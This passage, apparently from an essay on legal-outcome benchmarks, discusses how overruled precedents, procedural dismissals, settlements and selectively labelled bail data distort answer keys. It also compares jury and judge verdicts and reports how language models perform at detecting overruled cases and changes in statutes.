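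Keeping the last court's answer as the label is therefore the best simple policy for testing knowledge of the law, and the only sensible one for forecasting how a case will end. It doesn't help when a court later rejects the precedent in another case, or when the higher court refuses to hear the appeal. And when the last court has affirmed under a deferential standard, the label mostly reflects the trial judge's answer rather than the higher court's own view of the question.

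Keeping the trial court's answer makes more sense for testing judgment of facts, because the model and the trial judge face the same question. But the key then includes rulings that a higher court has found to be wrong.

A researcher can avoid the choice by recording each court's result, its votes and the standard of review it applied. The model can then answer two questions about the car crash, who should win and whether the trial judge's finding was clearly wrong, and the researcher can score each answer against the court that decided that question. This takes more work, because the rulings may be in different registers under different case numbers, and someone has to find the standard of review in the text of the opinion. But the researcher can later switch between using the first and last answers without going back to the court records.

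## What happens to the label when a precedent is overruled?

A court *overrules* a precedent when it decides in another case, often decades later, that the precedent is no longer good law. Unlike a reversal by a higher court, which replaces the result of the case, overruling doesn't change the old result. The old case's record still shows the same disposition, so its label looks sound even though no court would now follow the precedent.

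In 1982 an Atlanta police officer arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom for having sex with another man, which was a crime in Georgia. Prosecutors did not pursue the charge, but Hardwick sued to have the law struck down. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution gave him no right to such conduct. In 1998 police near Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner under a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court struck that law down, 6–3. Five of the six justices in the majority also overruled *Bowers*, writing that it "was not correct when it was decided, and it is not correct today".

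A dataset that includes both an overruled case and the case that overruled it contains almost the same question twice, with opposite labels. A model that answers consistently will get one of them wrong. The two *Lautsi* judgments create the same problem.

### How a precedent loses its force

Courts sometimes overrule only part of a precedent. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) held that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, and set different rules for each trimester. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court kept the right but dropped the trimester rules. Only the labels that depended on those rules went out of date.

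A precedent can also lose force without any court overruling it. Later judges criticize it, refuse to extend it, or *distinguish* it, which means finding that the new case differs in a way that matters. If enough judges do this, the precedent may govern almost no cases, but there is no date on which it stopped being law.

Legislatures can also override a ruling that interprets a statute rather than the Constitution. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over years of unequal pay. Congress changed the time limit in 2009, so the same claim could now succeed.

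Lawyers check whether a precedent still stands by using *citators*, commercial services whose editors flag later cases that weaken an earlier one. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models could classify how the later case treated the earlier one in 239 pairs. Only 30 of the later cases invalidated the precedent or recognized that another court had done so, while 156 limited or distinguished it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable category out of five for 79% of the pairs, compared with the 65% it would have scored by always answering "limited or distinguished". It correctly identified 21 of those 30 invalidations.

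The old judgment usually still binds its parties, whatever happens to the precedent. Ledbetter, for example, never got the money. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), seven sets of plaintiffs had sued department stores for fixing prices, and a judge dismissed all seven lawsuits for the same legal reason. Five appealed. While their appeals were pending, the Supreme Court rejected that reason in another case, so the five could continue. The other two had not appealed, and the Court held that they could not sue again, even if their dismissals rested on a mistake of law. Nearly identical claims therefore have opposite final outcomes on record. The main exceptions are in criminal law, where a prisoner convicted of something that the Constitution turns out to protect can usually have the conviction set aside.

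### Was the old label wrong?

The *Bowers* label still correctly records what the Court did, but whether it correctly records what the law required is disputed. One view is that judges discover what the law already is, so *Bowers* was always a mistake, as the *Lawrence* majority said. Another is that the Supreme Court's decisions make the law, so *Bowers* was the law until 2003 and its label was correct until then.

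American practice combines elements of both. Lawrence and Garner benefited from the new ruling even though police had arrested them while *Bowers* was still good law. But lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Court overrules it. A trial judge who applied *Bowers* in 1995 did what the law required of a trial judge, even if the justices had been wrong in 1986. So an answer key can reasonably label the lower court's ruling correct for its date and the precedent it followed an error.

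Always preferring the later answer works well enough for *Lawrence*, but it assumes that the later majority is right, even when most of the justices who have ruled on the question voted the other way. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled *Roe* and *Casey* and called *Roe* "egregiously wrong from the start". Three dissented. Chief Justice Roberts voted to uphold the Mississippi law at issue but would not have overruled *Roe* entirely. Of the 23 justices who sat in *Roe*, *Casey* or *Dobbs*, 14 voted to recognize or keep the right, eight voted against it, and Roberts did neither.

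That count shows that the latest answer is not a consensus the Court gradually reached, though it doesn't show who was right. Many people who think *Lawrence* corrected a mistake think *Dobbs* made one, and others think the reverse. The later label is the right choice for testing knowledge of current law, because courts now follow the later ruling. But a ruling isn't a better judgment just because it is later, and it may be overruled too. Justice Thomas wrote in *Dobbs* that the Court should reconsider *Lawrence*.

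### Can models tell that a case has been overruled?

If models could reliably spot overruled cases, researchers could use them to find outdated labels in their answer keys. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this ability in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from 1789 to 2025. In each pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case.

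The researchers gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. In three tasks, the models had to name the case or cases that decision overruled, confirm that it overruled a particular case, and answer whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
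|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some of these results are odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled cases in 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling in only 100, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Qwen3 named the right case in only five of 236 pairs even though it was given the decision, which may reflect a problem with the setup as much as with the model. The last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer was always "false" and a model that always answered "false" would score 100%.

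The open-ended task produced the most revealing errors. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and one answer named only one of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled *Miles v. Graham*, which was decided 11 years later. The same model rejected most impossible overrulings when asked about them directly, so it could compare two dates, but it didn't always do so when it had to find the overruled case itself.

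Accuracy was also lower on older decisions. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases in 82% of pairs decided since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The earliest group has 17 pairs, so Gemini's decline could be chance, but GPT-5's is too large to be. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training on mostly modern legal text. The models may also simply have memorized famous modern overrulings.

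All five models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of newer models, on statutes. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but courts generally still apply the old laws to events before that date. The models received the facts and claims from judgments of 2022 to 2024 and had to list the provisions that applied. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court listed, divided by the number that either listed.

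Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 on cases governed by the new code and 0.01 on cases governed by the old law. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at their highest reasoning settings, scored 0.72 and 0.74 on the new-code cases and 0.32 and 0.33 on the old-law cases, so the gap is smaller but still large. The earlier models mostly knew the rules, since on a separate quiz they could tell an old provision from its replacement at least 88% of the time. Their usual mistake was to assume that the new code applied.

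Other tests have found the opposite mistake. *PLawBench* (2026) reports that GPT models cited repealed statutes. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 got every case right on long-settled topics in contract law, but only seven of the ten cases that involved a 2018 Indian amendment or related changes. So a researcher can't assume that a model's legal errors consistently favor either the new law or the old.

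### Drift without any overruling

Outcomes can drift even if no court overrules anything. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, divided 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after Russia's annexation of Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Ovcharov trained four small language models on one period at a time and tested them on all three. They had to predict whether the court granted a claim, granted it in part or dismissed it. These are the averaged F1 scores, out of 100, for one of the models, XLM-R Large:

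| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

This model lost 27.2 points when it was trained on prewar cases and tested on the latest ones, the largest drop among the four models. The smallest was 11.2. When the models were trained on the latest cases and tested on prewar ones, the two pretrained on legal text lost 3.8 and 5.5 points, while the other two did better than on cases from the period they were trained on.

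These figures combine the effect of the training period with the difficulty of the test cases, because the recent cases are harder for every model. Comparing results within each column is fairer, since the test cases stay the same. On the latest cases, the four models scored 13 to 18 points lower when trained on prewar decisions instead of recent ones. On prewar cases, training on recent decisions changed scores by less than four points in either direction. So the drift is smaller than the headline figure, but it still mostly affects models trained on older decisions and tested on newer cases.

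The asymmetry may depend on the method. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), a simpler word-counting program also lost 27.9 points going forward. Comparing down the columns instead gives losses of 10.7 points going forward and 7.0 going back.

Ovcharov's explanation is that law accumulates. Recent judgments still cite old rules, while old judgments could not cite rules that did not yet exist. This is plausible, but some of the examples don't fit, because the new wartime crimes the study mentions would not appear in civil and commercial cases.

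Retraining XLM-R Large on the three periods in date order raised its score by 19.0 points on the latest cases and 1.8 points on prewar ones. Retraining it in reverse order lowered its score on the latest cases by 12.2 points. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because they come from only two runs in date order and one in reverse.

The same problem affects scores on older benchmarks that mix years at random. *PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a program scored 0.796 on Strasbourg cases when training and test cases came from the same years, but 0.677 when it predicted later cases from earlier ones.

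### Keeping an answer key current

The simplest remedy is to date every label, since court records nearly always include the date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that only ten give a date for every item. But one date may not be enough. In the Chinese cases, the date of the events mattered, whereas in *Lawrence* the Court applied its new rule to an arrest five years earlier. Careful labeling requires both the date of the ruling and the date of the events, though even these don't show whether the law has changed since.

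A researcher can also ask what the law was on a given date. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court held that a dead woman's sister could not inherit a social security payment because the statute did not list siblings, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that uses the current statute will answer that the sister can inherit, and will be marked wrong because the label comes from the 2014 ruling.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of such mix-ups by giving 13 models either the current text of the law or the text in force when the court ruled. The current text lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but made no difference where the amendment had changed only the wording. For repealed laws, it lowered scores by 0.79 points. Agreement with the court's verdict fell only slightly, from 59.2% to 57.6% on amended laws and from 58.4% to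 53.9% on repealed ones. The wrong version mostly damaged the models' reasoning, which a yes-or-no label doesn't measure.

Supplying the right text takes a lot of work because someone has to collect every version, and the Thai collection alone holds 394,943 dated texts. Adding a reminder to the prompt takes almost no effort, but it helps some models much more than others. When Huang and colleagues told models to consider when the events took place, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from 0.14 to 0.47, while Claude Opus 4.6 only reached 0.11. The question must also be precise, because "What did the Constitution require in 1986?" has two defensible answers for *Bowers*, while "How would the Supreme Court have ruled in 1986?" has one.

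Removing overruled cases simplifies the answer key, but it discards some of the best tests of whether a model's answers reflect changes in the law. It also requires finding every overruled case. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool that leaves out general case law because its makers had no reliable way to tell which cases were still good law. Flagging overruled cases keeps them usable, though the flags can be wrong. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) used language models to find statements of law that the Supreme Court had later overruled. Human checkers accepted 74% of these, compared with 89% of all the statements they checked. The method also cannot flag rulings that Congress replaced, such as *Ledbetter*. And flagging *Bowers* leaves the lower-court rulings that followed it between 1986 and 2003 unflagged unless someone traces the citations.

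Flags and dated texts also go out of date, so the answer key needs regular checks. An earlier Thai benchmark by the same group used the statutes of 2024, and within two years 2.3% of its citations were out of date. At that pace, a yearly check would catch most changes to statutes before they distorted scores much. Checking takes staff time, and each correction makes new scores slightly harder to compare with old ones unless the researcher keeps every version of the key. A fixed schedule is also less suited to sudden changes such as *Dobbs*, which made every label that depended on *Roe* out of date at once.

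## What does an outcome show when the court never reached the merits?

*Bowers* was overruled, but it did decide the question Hardwick raised. Many cases end without a decision on the merits, because the court can't or won't hear them or because the parties settle. Most criminal convictions follow a guilty plea, so nobody tests the evidence at trial. The record shows a disposition in all these cases, and a researcher can still turn it into a label.

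### Seven endings that decide nothing about the merits

To sue in a US federal court, a person needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the government's decision to make an abortion pill easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used the drug, so it did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

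A claim or appeal can also come too late. Keith Bowles, convicted of murder in Ohio, had 14 days to file a federal appeal. A federal judge mistakenly told him he had 17, and he filed on day 16. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that he had missed the deadline, so the appeals court could not consider his arguments.

Sometimes the court has no *jurisdiction*, or legal power to hear the case. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), immigration officials approved Amina Bouarfa's visa petition for her husband, then revoked the approval because they concluded that his earlier marriage was a sham. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such revocations. It did not consider whether the officials were right about the marriage.

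The Strasbourg court can declare a complaint *inadmissible*, for example because the applicant did not try the national courts first. In *Korolev v. Russia* (2010), it turned away a complaint about an unpaid debt of less than one euro because the applicant had suffered no significant disadvantage. But the court can also reject a complaint as "manifestly ill-founded" after looking at its substance, so it thought some inadmissible complaints were plainly weak.

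A case becomes *moot* when the court has nothing left to put right. New York City once barred licensed gun owners from taking their handguns to shooting ranges or second homes outside the city. Some of them sued, and after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the city dropped the rule. In 2020 the Court held that the challenge to the old rule was moot.

The last two endings occur in courts that choose their cases. In *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950), the Supreme Court refused to review a ruling in favor of radio stations that had broadcast reports about a murder suspect. Justice Frankfurter explained that a refusal means only that fewer than four justices wanted to hear the case. The Court can also agree to hear a case and later dismiss the review as "improvidently granted". In *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), investors had sued over the company's statements on the misuse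 of user data. The Court heard argument and then dismissed the case in a single sentence, which left in place a ruling that let the suit proceed.

A yes-or-no label records each of these endings as a loss for somebody. If it tracks whether the original claimant won, it marks the doctors, Bowles, Bouarfa, Korolev and the gun owners as losing. If it tracks whether the party that asked for review won, it marks Maryland and Facebook as losing. "Lost" is nearly the opposite of what happened to the gun owners, who got the rule changed. A model that thinks the immigration officials were wrong about the marriage would be marked wrong, even though the ruling never discussed that question. The gun case could also produce a false win. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling against the owners, so a dataset that counts this as a successful appeal would record a win on a question the Court left open.

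Votes can be just as misleading. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the majority held that the challengers had no right to court review of the agency's decision. According to Stiglitz, the dissenters would have reached the merits and ruled against the agency. A soft label based on those votes would combine answers to two different questions.

### How few cases get a full decision

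Official figures on how common these endings are come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. The American figures cover the year to September 30, 2025.

| Cases in 2025 | Number | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
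| Strasbourg applications decided | 38,573 | 74.1% inadmissible, 7.7% struck out, 18.2% by judgment |
| US federal civil cases closed | 407,379 | 0.4% reached trial |
| US federal criminal cases sentenced | 66,662 | 97.7% guilty plea, 2.3% trial |

For the Strasbourg court, the majority baseline depends heavily on which cases are included. The Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* states that 816 of the Court's 914 judgments in 2025 found a violation, so a model that always answered "violation" would be right about 89% of them. But those judgments covered only 18.2% of the applications the Court decided. If the Court found violations at the same rate across the applications covered by those judgments, the model's answer would match the Court's outcome in about 16% of all decided applications.

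The Court *strikes out* a case when it removes the case from its list without ruling on the merits. It struck out 1,074 applications because the parties had settled, and 174 more because the government made a *unilateral declaration*, in which it admits a violation and offers to put it right. A dataset that labeled those 174 "no violation" would contradict the government's admission.

The share of American civil cases that go to trial fell from 4.3% in 1990 to the 0.4% cited earlier. Judges decide many cases on the merits without a trial, for instance by granting *summary judgment* when the important facts are not in dispute, so the other 99.6% did not all settle or end on a technicality.

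A conviction after a guilty plea records what the defendant admitted, often in exchange for a lesser charge or a shorter sentence, and some innocent people plead guilty. If the defendant was charged with robbery and pleaded guilty to theft, a model that reads the facts and answers "robbery" may be more accurate than the label. In immigration cases, 0.3% of convictions followed a trial, compared with 25.2% for murder, so a dataset limited to contested trials would contain a very different mix of crimes from convictions overall.

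### Why decided cases are unlike settled ones

Settlement matters more if settled disputes differ from the ones courts decide, and George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that they do. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out the argument and reviews the evidence.

Imagine placing every car accident on a line according to how carelessly the defendant drove. The law sets a boundary on that line. The plaintiff, who is suing, wins every case beyond it and loses the rest. Both sides know where the boundary is, but each can only estimate where their own accident falls, with some random error. Each side then works out the probability that the plaintiff will win, which is Pₚ for the plaintiff and P_d for the defendant. If J is the damages at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling, they go to trial when

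Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

The two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff rates its chance of winning higher than the defendant does, by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial. Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial costs each side $15,000 more than a settlement. The right-hand side is then 0.30, so they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points.

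Suppose also that the plaintiff places the accident further along the line than the defendant does, by one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error). The effect of that disagreement depends on how close the case is to the boundary:

| | Close case | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate of winning | 50% | 99.9% |
| Defendant's estimate of the same | 16% | 97.7% |
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $35,000 | $84,900 |
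| Most the defendant will pay | $31,000 | $112,700 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

Clear cases settle, and the cases that go to trial cluster near the line between a win for the plaintiff and a win for the defendant. As the parties predict outcomes more accurately, the plaintiffs' share of wins at trial approaches 50%, regardless of the legal standard.

That prediction holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake, predict the result very accurately, and settle whenever some deal would suit them both. It can also fail if one side knows more than the other. The stakes are unequal in malpractice cases, for example, because the doctor has a reputation to lose as well as money. Doctors may therefore settle the cases they expect to lose and win more than half of the cases that go to trial.

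Priest and Klein thought the real world was close to these conditions because only about 1% of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two thirds in the United States and often at 20% or lower in other countries. Nearly all the studies that checked whether plaintiffs win half of trials found that they don't.

The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In one study, experts reviewed malpractice claim files, including those of settled claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Klerman tested the claim with cases from thirteenth-century England, where for a time judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty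 in 82% of the litigated cases but only 37% of the settled ones. Courts saw more of the weak claims in the first study and more of the strong ones in the second, so a researcher can't assume that a court's decided cases are skewed in any particular way.

### Testing the theory with predicted odds

Plaintiffs could win half of all trials even if no case were close, because half could be certain wins and half certain losses. Stiglitz therefore tested Priest and Klein's theory with predicted probabilities instead of actual win rates, using forecasts for 56 US Supreme Court cases from the 2024 term. The average predicted probability of reversal was about 65%, and very few cases looked certain for either side. Stiglitz concludes that this largely supports the theory, after allowing for the justices' preference for hearing cases they want to reverse.

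The support is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster with little information also gives middling probabilities. A program that gave every case the same 73% chance of reversal, the Court's overall rate that term, would make every case look uncertain. Stiglitz's model used more information than that, but it was right in every case where its confidence was at least 75%, so some of those cases may have been clearer than its probabilities indicated. The model also used the oral arguments, which the parties had not heard when they were deciding whether to settle.

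The justices' choice of cases could also produce the pattern even if settlement had no effect, since they often take questions that have divided lower courts. Stiglitz suggests that a better test would be to make the same kind of forecast for cases that ended in the appeals courts and compare the two sets.

### When the court's decision hides the answer

A judge deciding on bail has to predict, among other things, whether the defendant would return for trial. That prediction can be checked only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) studies this situation, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a meaningful label. Procedural endings have the same effect, because when a judge dismisses a claim as late, nobody learns whether it had merit.

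Court records can make the missing answers hard to notice. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. Of the defendants who were denied bail, 99.99% are recorded as appearing in court, but they appeared because they were in jail, so the records don't show whether they would have appeared if released.

The researchers tried five ways of handling such cases: keeping the recorded label, assuming that everyone in jail would have failed to appear, leaving these cases out, giving extra weight to released defendants who resembled the jailed ones, and copying the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. Nobody can check the assumptions behind these methods, yet the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of program.

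Differences between judges can recover some of the missing answers. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 900 |
| Released and failed to return | 30 | 90 |
| Jailed, so nobody knows | 400 | 100 |
| Failures if all 1,000 had been released | 30 to 430 | 90 to 190 |

We can tell from the strict judge's records alone only that between 3% and 43% of defendants would have failed to return. Because the lenient judge's defendants are much the same on average, we can use their records to narrow the range to between 9% and 19%.

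Researchers can also use the lenient judge's records to test an algorithm. They have it choose 300 of the 900 released defendants to jail, then count the failures among the other 600, whose outcomes are all known. If there are fewer than 30, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while releasing just as many people. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, credit this method with showing that algorithms could outperform some judges. But the comparison relies on the lenient judge having already jailed 100 defendants.

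The lenient judge released 300 more people and had 60 more failures. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, these figures suggest that 20% of the extra defendants failed to return. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example where a similar assumption fails. One judge holds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another holds 55% of negligent people and 45% of careful people liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall but is much easier on the careful ones. Chen and colleagues show that an exact answer requires strong assumptions about factors that judges see but the data omit. Without those assumptions, the method gives only a range.

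Comparing judges provides no information about defendants whom every judge would jail. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They propose treating the judges' decision as the correct label wherever judges consistently agree. This is reasonable if the judges agree because they are experts, but it also copies any mistake they all make into the labels.

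### Labeling procedural endings

The same comparison could in principle work for claims that one judge dismisses for lack of standing and another would hear. But it can't supply an answer on the merits for a claim that every judge would dismiss.

The practical remedy is to record the ground of each decision, such as "no standing", "too late", "moot" or "merits", and score the merits decisions separately. Suppose the court dismisses 40 of a dataset's 100 cases on procedural grounds and decides the other 60 on the merits, 30 of them for the claimant. A model that always answers "the claimant lost" scores 70% overall but only 50% on the merits decisions.

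Dropping the procedural cases would also prevent the inflated score. But a good legal adviser should notice a missed deadline, so it is more useful to keep those cases and ask separately whether the court may hear the claim. Researchers who want to forecast how cases end also need them. When the disposition is only "dismissed" or "affirmed", someone has to read the opinion to record the ground for the ruling.

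No widely used benchmark appears to do all of this. The Swiss dataset leaves out inadmissible appeals, and the standard Strasbourg datasets contain only cases that reached a judgment. These exclusions avoid most of the false labels, but they mean the datasets can't be used to test whether a model recognizes a case that the court won't hear. Steging and Zbiegień report separate scores for known and unknown outcomes, but only for small statistical programs that predict whether defendants will appear.

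Stiglitz comes closest for the Supreme Court, with separate scores by subject. The model got 11 of 12 cases right under "judicial power", a subject that includes many disputes about whether a court may hear a case. But it was wrong on both *Bouarfa* and *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, which also concerned jurisdiction, so at least one of them must be listed under a different subject. A case's subject label is therefore a poor guide to why the case ended. For Strasbourg, the *ECHR Analytics Dashboard* already counts the most common grounds of inadmissibility, so a benchmark that records them should be feasible.

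## Do juries and judges reach the same verdicts?

At every jury trial, a judge hears the evidence alongside the jurors, so researchers can ask what verdict the judge would have given and compare it with the jury's. The comparison shows how much the label on a criminal trial depends on whether a judge or a jury decides the case.

### Two studies, almost fifty years apart

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) compares the verdicts of juries and judges in 3,576 American criminal trials from the 1950s. In questionnaires about these trials, 555 judges reported, among other things, the verdict they would have reached without a jury.

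*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The National Center for State Courts had collected the data to study hung juries (those that cannot agree on a verdict). Judges received a questionnaire when the jury left to deliberate and recorded their own verdict before the jury returned, so the jury's verdict could not influence theirs.

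Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, sets the two studies side by side without the hung juries, which leaves 290 of the newer trials:

| | 1950s: jury acquits | 1950s: jury convicts | 2000–01: jury acquits | 2000–01: jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 14.2% | 2.3% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would convict | 17.9% | 65.6% | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older trials and 77% of the newer ones. Because judges and juries both convicted most defendants, chance alone would produce 62% agreement in each study. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47 for the older trials and 0.38 for the newer ones.

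These figures are a reason for caution about using either verdict as an answer key. If a researcher used the judges' verdicts as the key for the newer trials, always answering "guilty" would score 82%, while the real juries, who heard all the evidence, would score 77%. If the researcher used the juries' verdicts instead, the judges would score 77% and always answering "guilty" would score 70%.

Agreement also varied by place, from 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against giving these differences too much weight. Prosecutors and defense lawyers in each city choose which cases to plea-bargain partly by guessing what local juries will do, so the juries in the four cities saw different kinds of cases.

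### Why judges convict more often

When judge and jury disagreed in the 1950s trials, the judge was almost eight times as likely as the jury to be the one favoring conviction. In the newer trials, the judge was about three times as likely.

One explanation is that juries demand more proof. In the newer study, judges and jurors rated the strength of the evidence on a seven-point scale. Among the trials that judges placed in the middle of the scale, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 35, and the reverse happened in only 10. By the jurors' ratings, the counts were 37 and 10. So judges were more willing to convict on middling evidence. Complicated evidence doesn't seem to be the cause, since judges and juries agreed in 76% of the trials that judges considered simple and 81% of those they considered moderately complex. Judges rated only 13 trials as highly complex.

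The standards of proof that judges and jurors say they use are a poor guide to how their verdicts compare. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 survey that asked both groups to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Judges averaged 89% and jurors 79%. If they applied those thresholds, jurors would convict more readily than judges.

Kalven and Zeisel also thought juries demanded more proof, but their best-known explanation is the *liberation hypothesis*, which holds that jurors feel free to follow their sympathy for the defendant or their dislike of a law when the evidence is close. They attributed 54% of disagreements to differing views of the evidence and 40% to such feelings. These figures came entirely from the judges' explanations of verdicts they disagreed with.

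Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, tested the hypothesis on 289 of the newer trials, using jurors' ratings of their sympathy for the defendant and of how fair the law was. In trials the jurors considered close, the only predictor of an acquittal that the judge would have opposed was a clean criminal record; neither rating predicted one. Across all the trials, juries acquitted against the judge's view in 30% of cases where the defendant had no record and 13.5% where the defendant had one. Jurors reported slightly less sympathy for the defendants they acquitted than for those they convicted, perhaps because an acquitted defendant no longer needed it. Farrell and Givelber conclude that juries weigh the evidence differently from judges and do not abandon it for sentiment.

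That conclusion is probably too firm. Jurors rated their feelings after the verdict and may not have recognized how much those feelings had influenced them. A clean record can also arouse sympathy, so counting it as evidence partly assumes the conclusion. And jurors' doubts about the law did predict disagreement in trials that the *judge* thought close. Still, the judges' explanations are weaker evidence than the jurors' ratings. Judges in the newer study correctly predicted the jury's verdict only 81% of the time.

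English judges show a similar pattern. *What the Crown Court Study tells* (Zander, 2026) revisits questionnaires from more than 800 jury trials in February 1992. Judges were surprised by 4% of convictions and 25% of acquittals. Surprise is a looser measure than disagreement, because a judge may expect a verdict that he or she would not have given. The judges called 71% of acquittals understandable in light of the evidence and only 4% inexplicable. The British government now plans to have judges try cases without juries when the likely sentence is three years or less, and Zander expects fewer acquittals as a result.

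### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

None of this shows whether the judge or the jury was right. Direct evidence, such as a DNA test that clears a prisoner, exists for very few cases. But Spencer shows that the agreement rate alone gives a rough estimate of accuracy.

Suppose judge and jury each reach the correct verdict with probability p, and neither's errors depend on the other's. There are only two possible verdicts, so they agree when both are right, which has probability p², or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate a is therefore

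a = p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1

Solving for p gives

p = 0.5 × (1 + √(2a − 1))

For the newer trials, a is 0.769 and the square root is 0.73, so p is 0.87. For the 1950s trials, p is 0.89. The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign before the square root, under which judge and jury in the newer trials would each be right only 13% of the time. The agreement rate can't rule this out, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree often. Spencer takes the higher value, and so assumes that both are right more often than not.

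A "correct" verdict can mean either the one that the evidence justified under the law or the one that somebody who knew all the facts would give. The formula is the same for both, but a guilty defendant whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove should be acquitted under the first meaning and convicted under the second.

The estimate assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate and make independent errors, and both assumptions probably make it too high. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries in the newer trials falls from 87% to 82%.

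Shared errors can lower it much further, as a count of 100 trials shows. Judge and jury disagree in 23 of them, and in each of those exactly one is right. If they are equally accurate, each is right in 11.5. Their overall accuracy then depends on how many of the 77 shared verdicts are correct:

| Wrong verdicts among the 77 shared ones | Accuracy of judge and of jury |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% |
| About 2 (independent errors) | 87% |
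| 10 | 78.5% |
| 20 | 68.5% |

The 87% estimate is close to the highest accuracy possible for a judge and jury who are equally accurate and agree 77% of the time. It assumes that their errors are independent, which would mean they almost never make the same mistake. But they hear the same witnesses, and a good liar may fool them both.

### Wrongful convictions and acquittals

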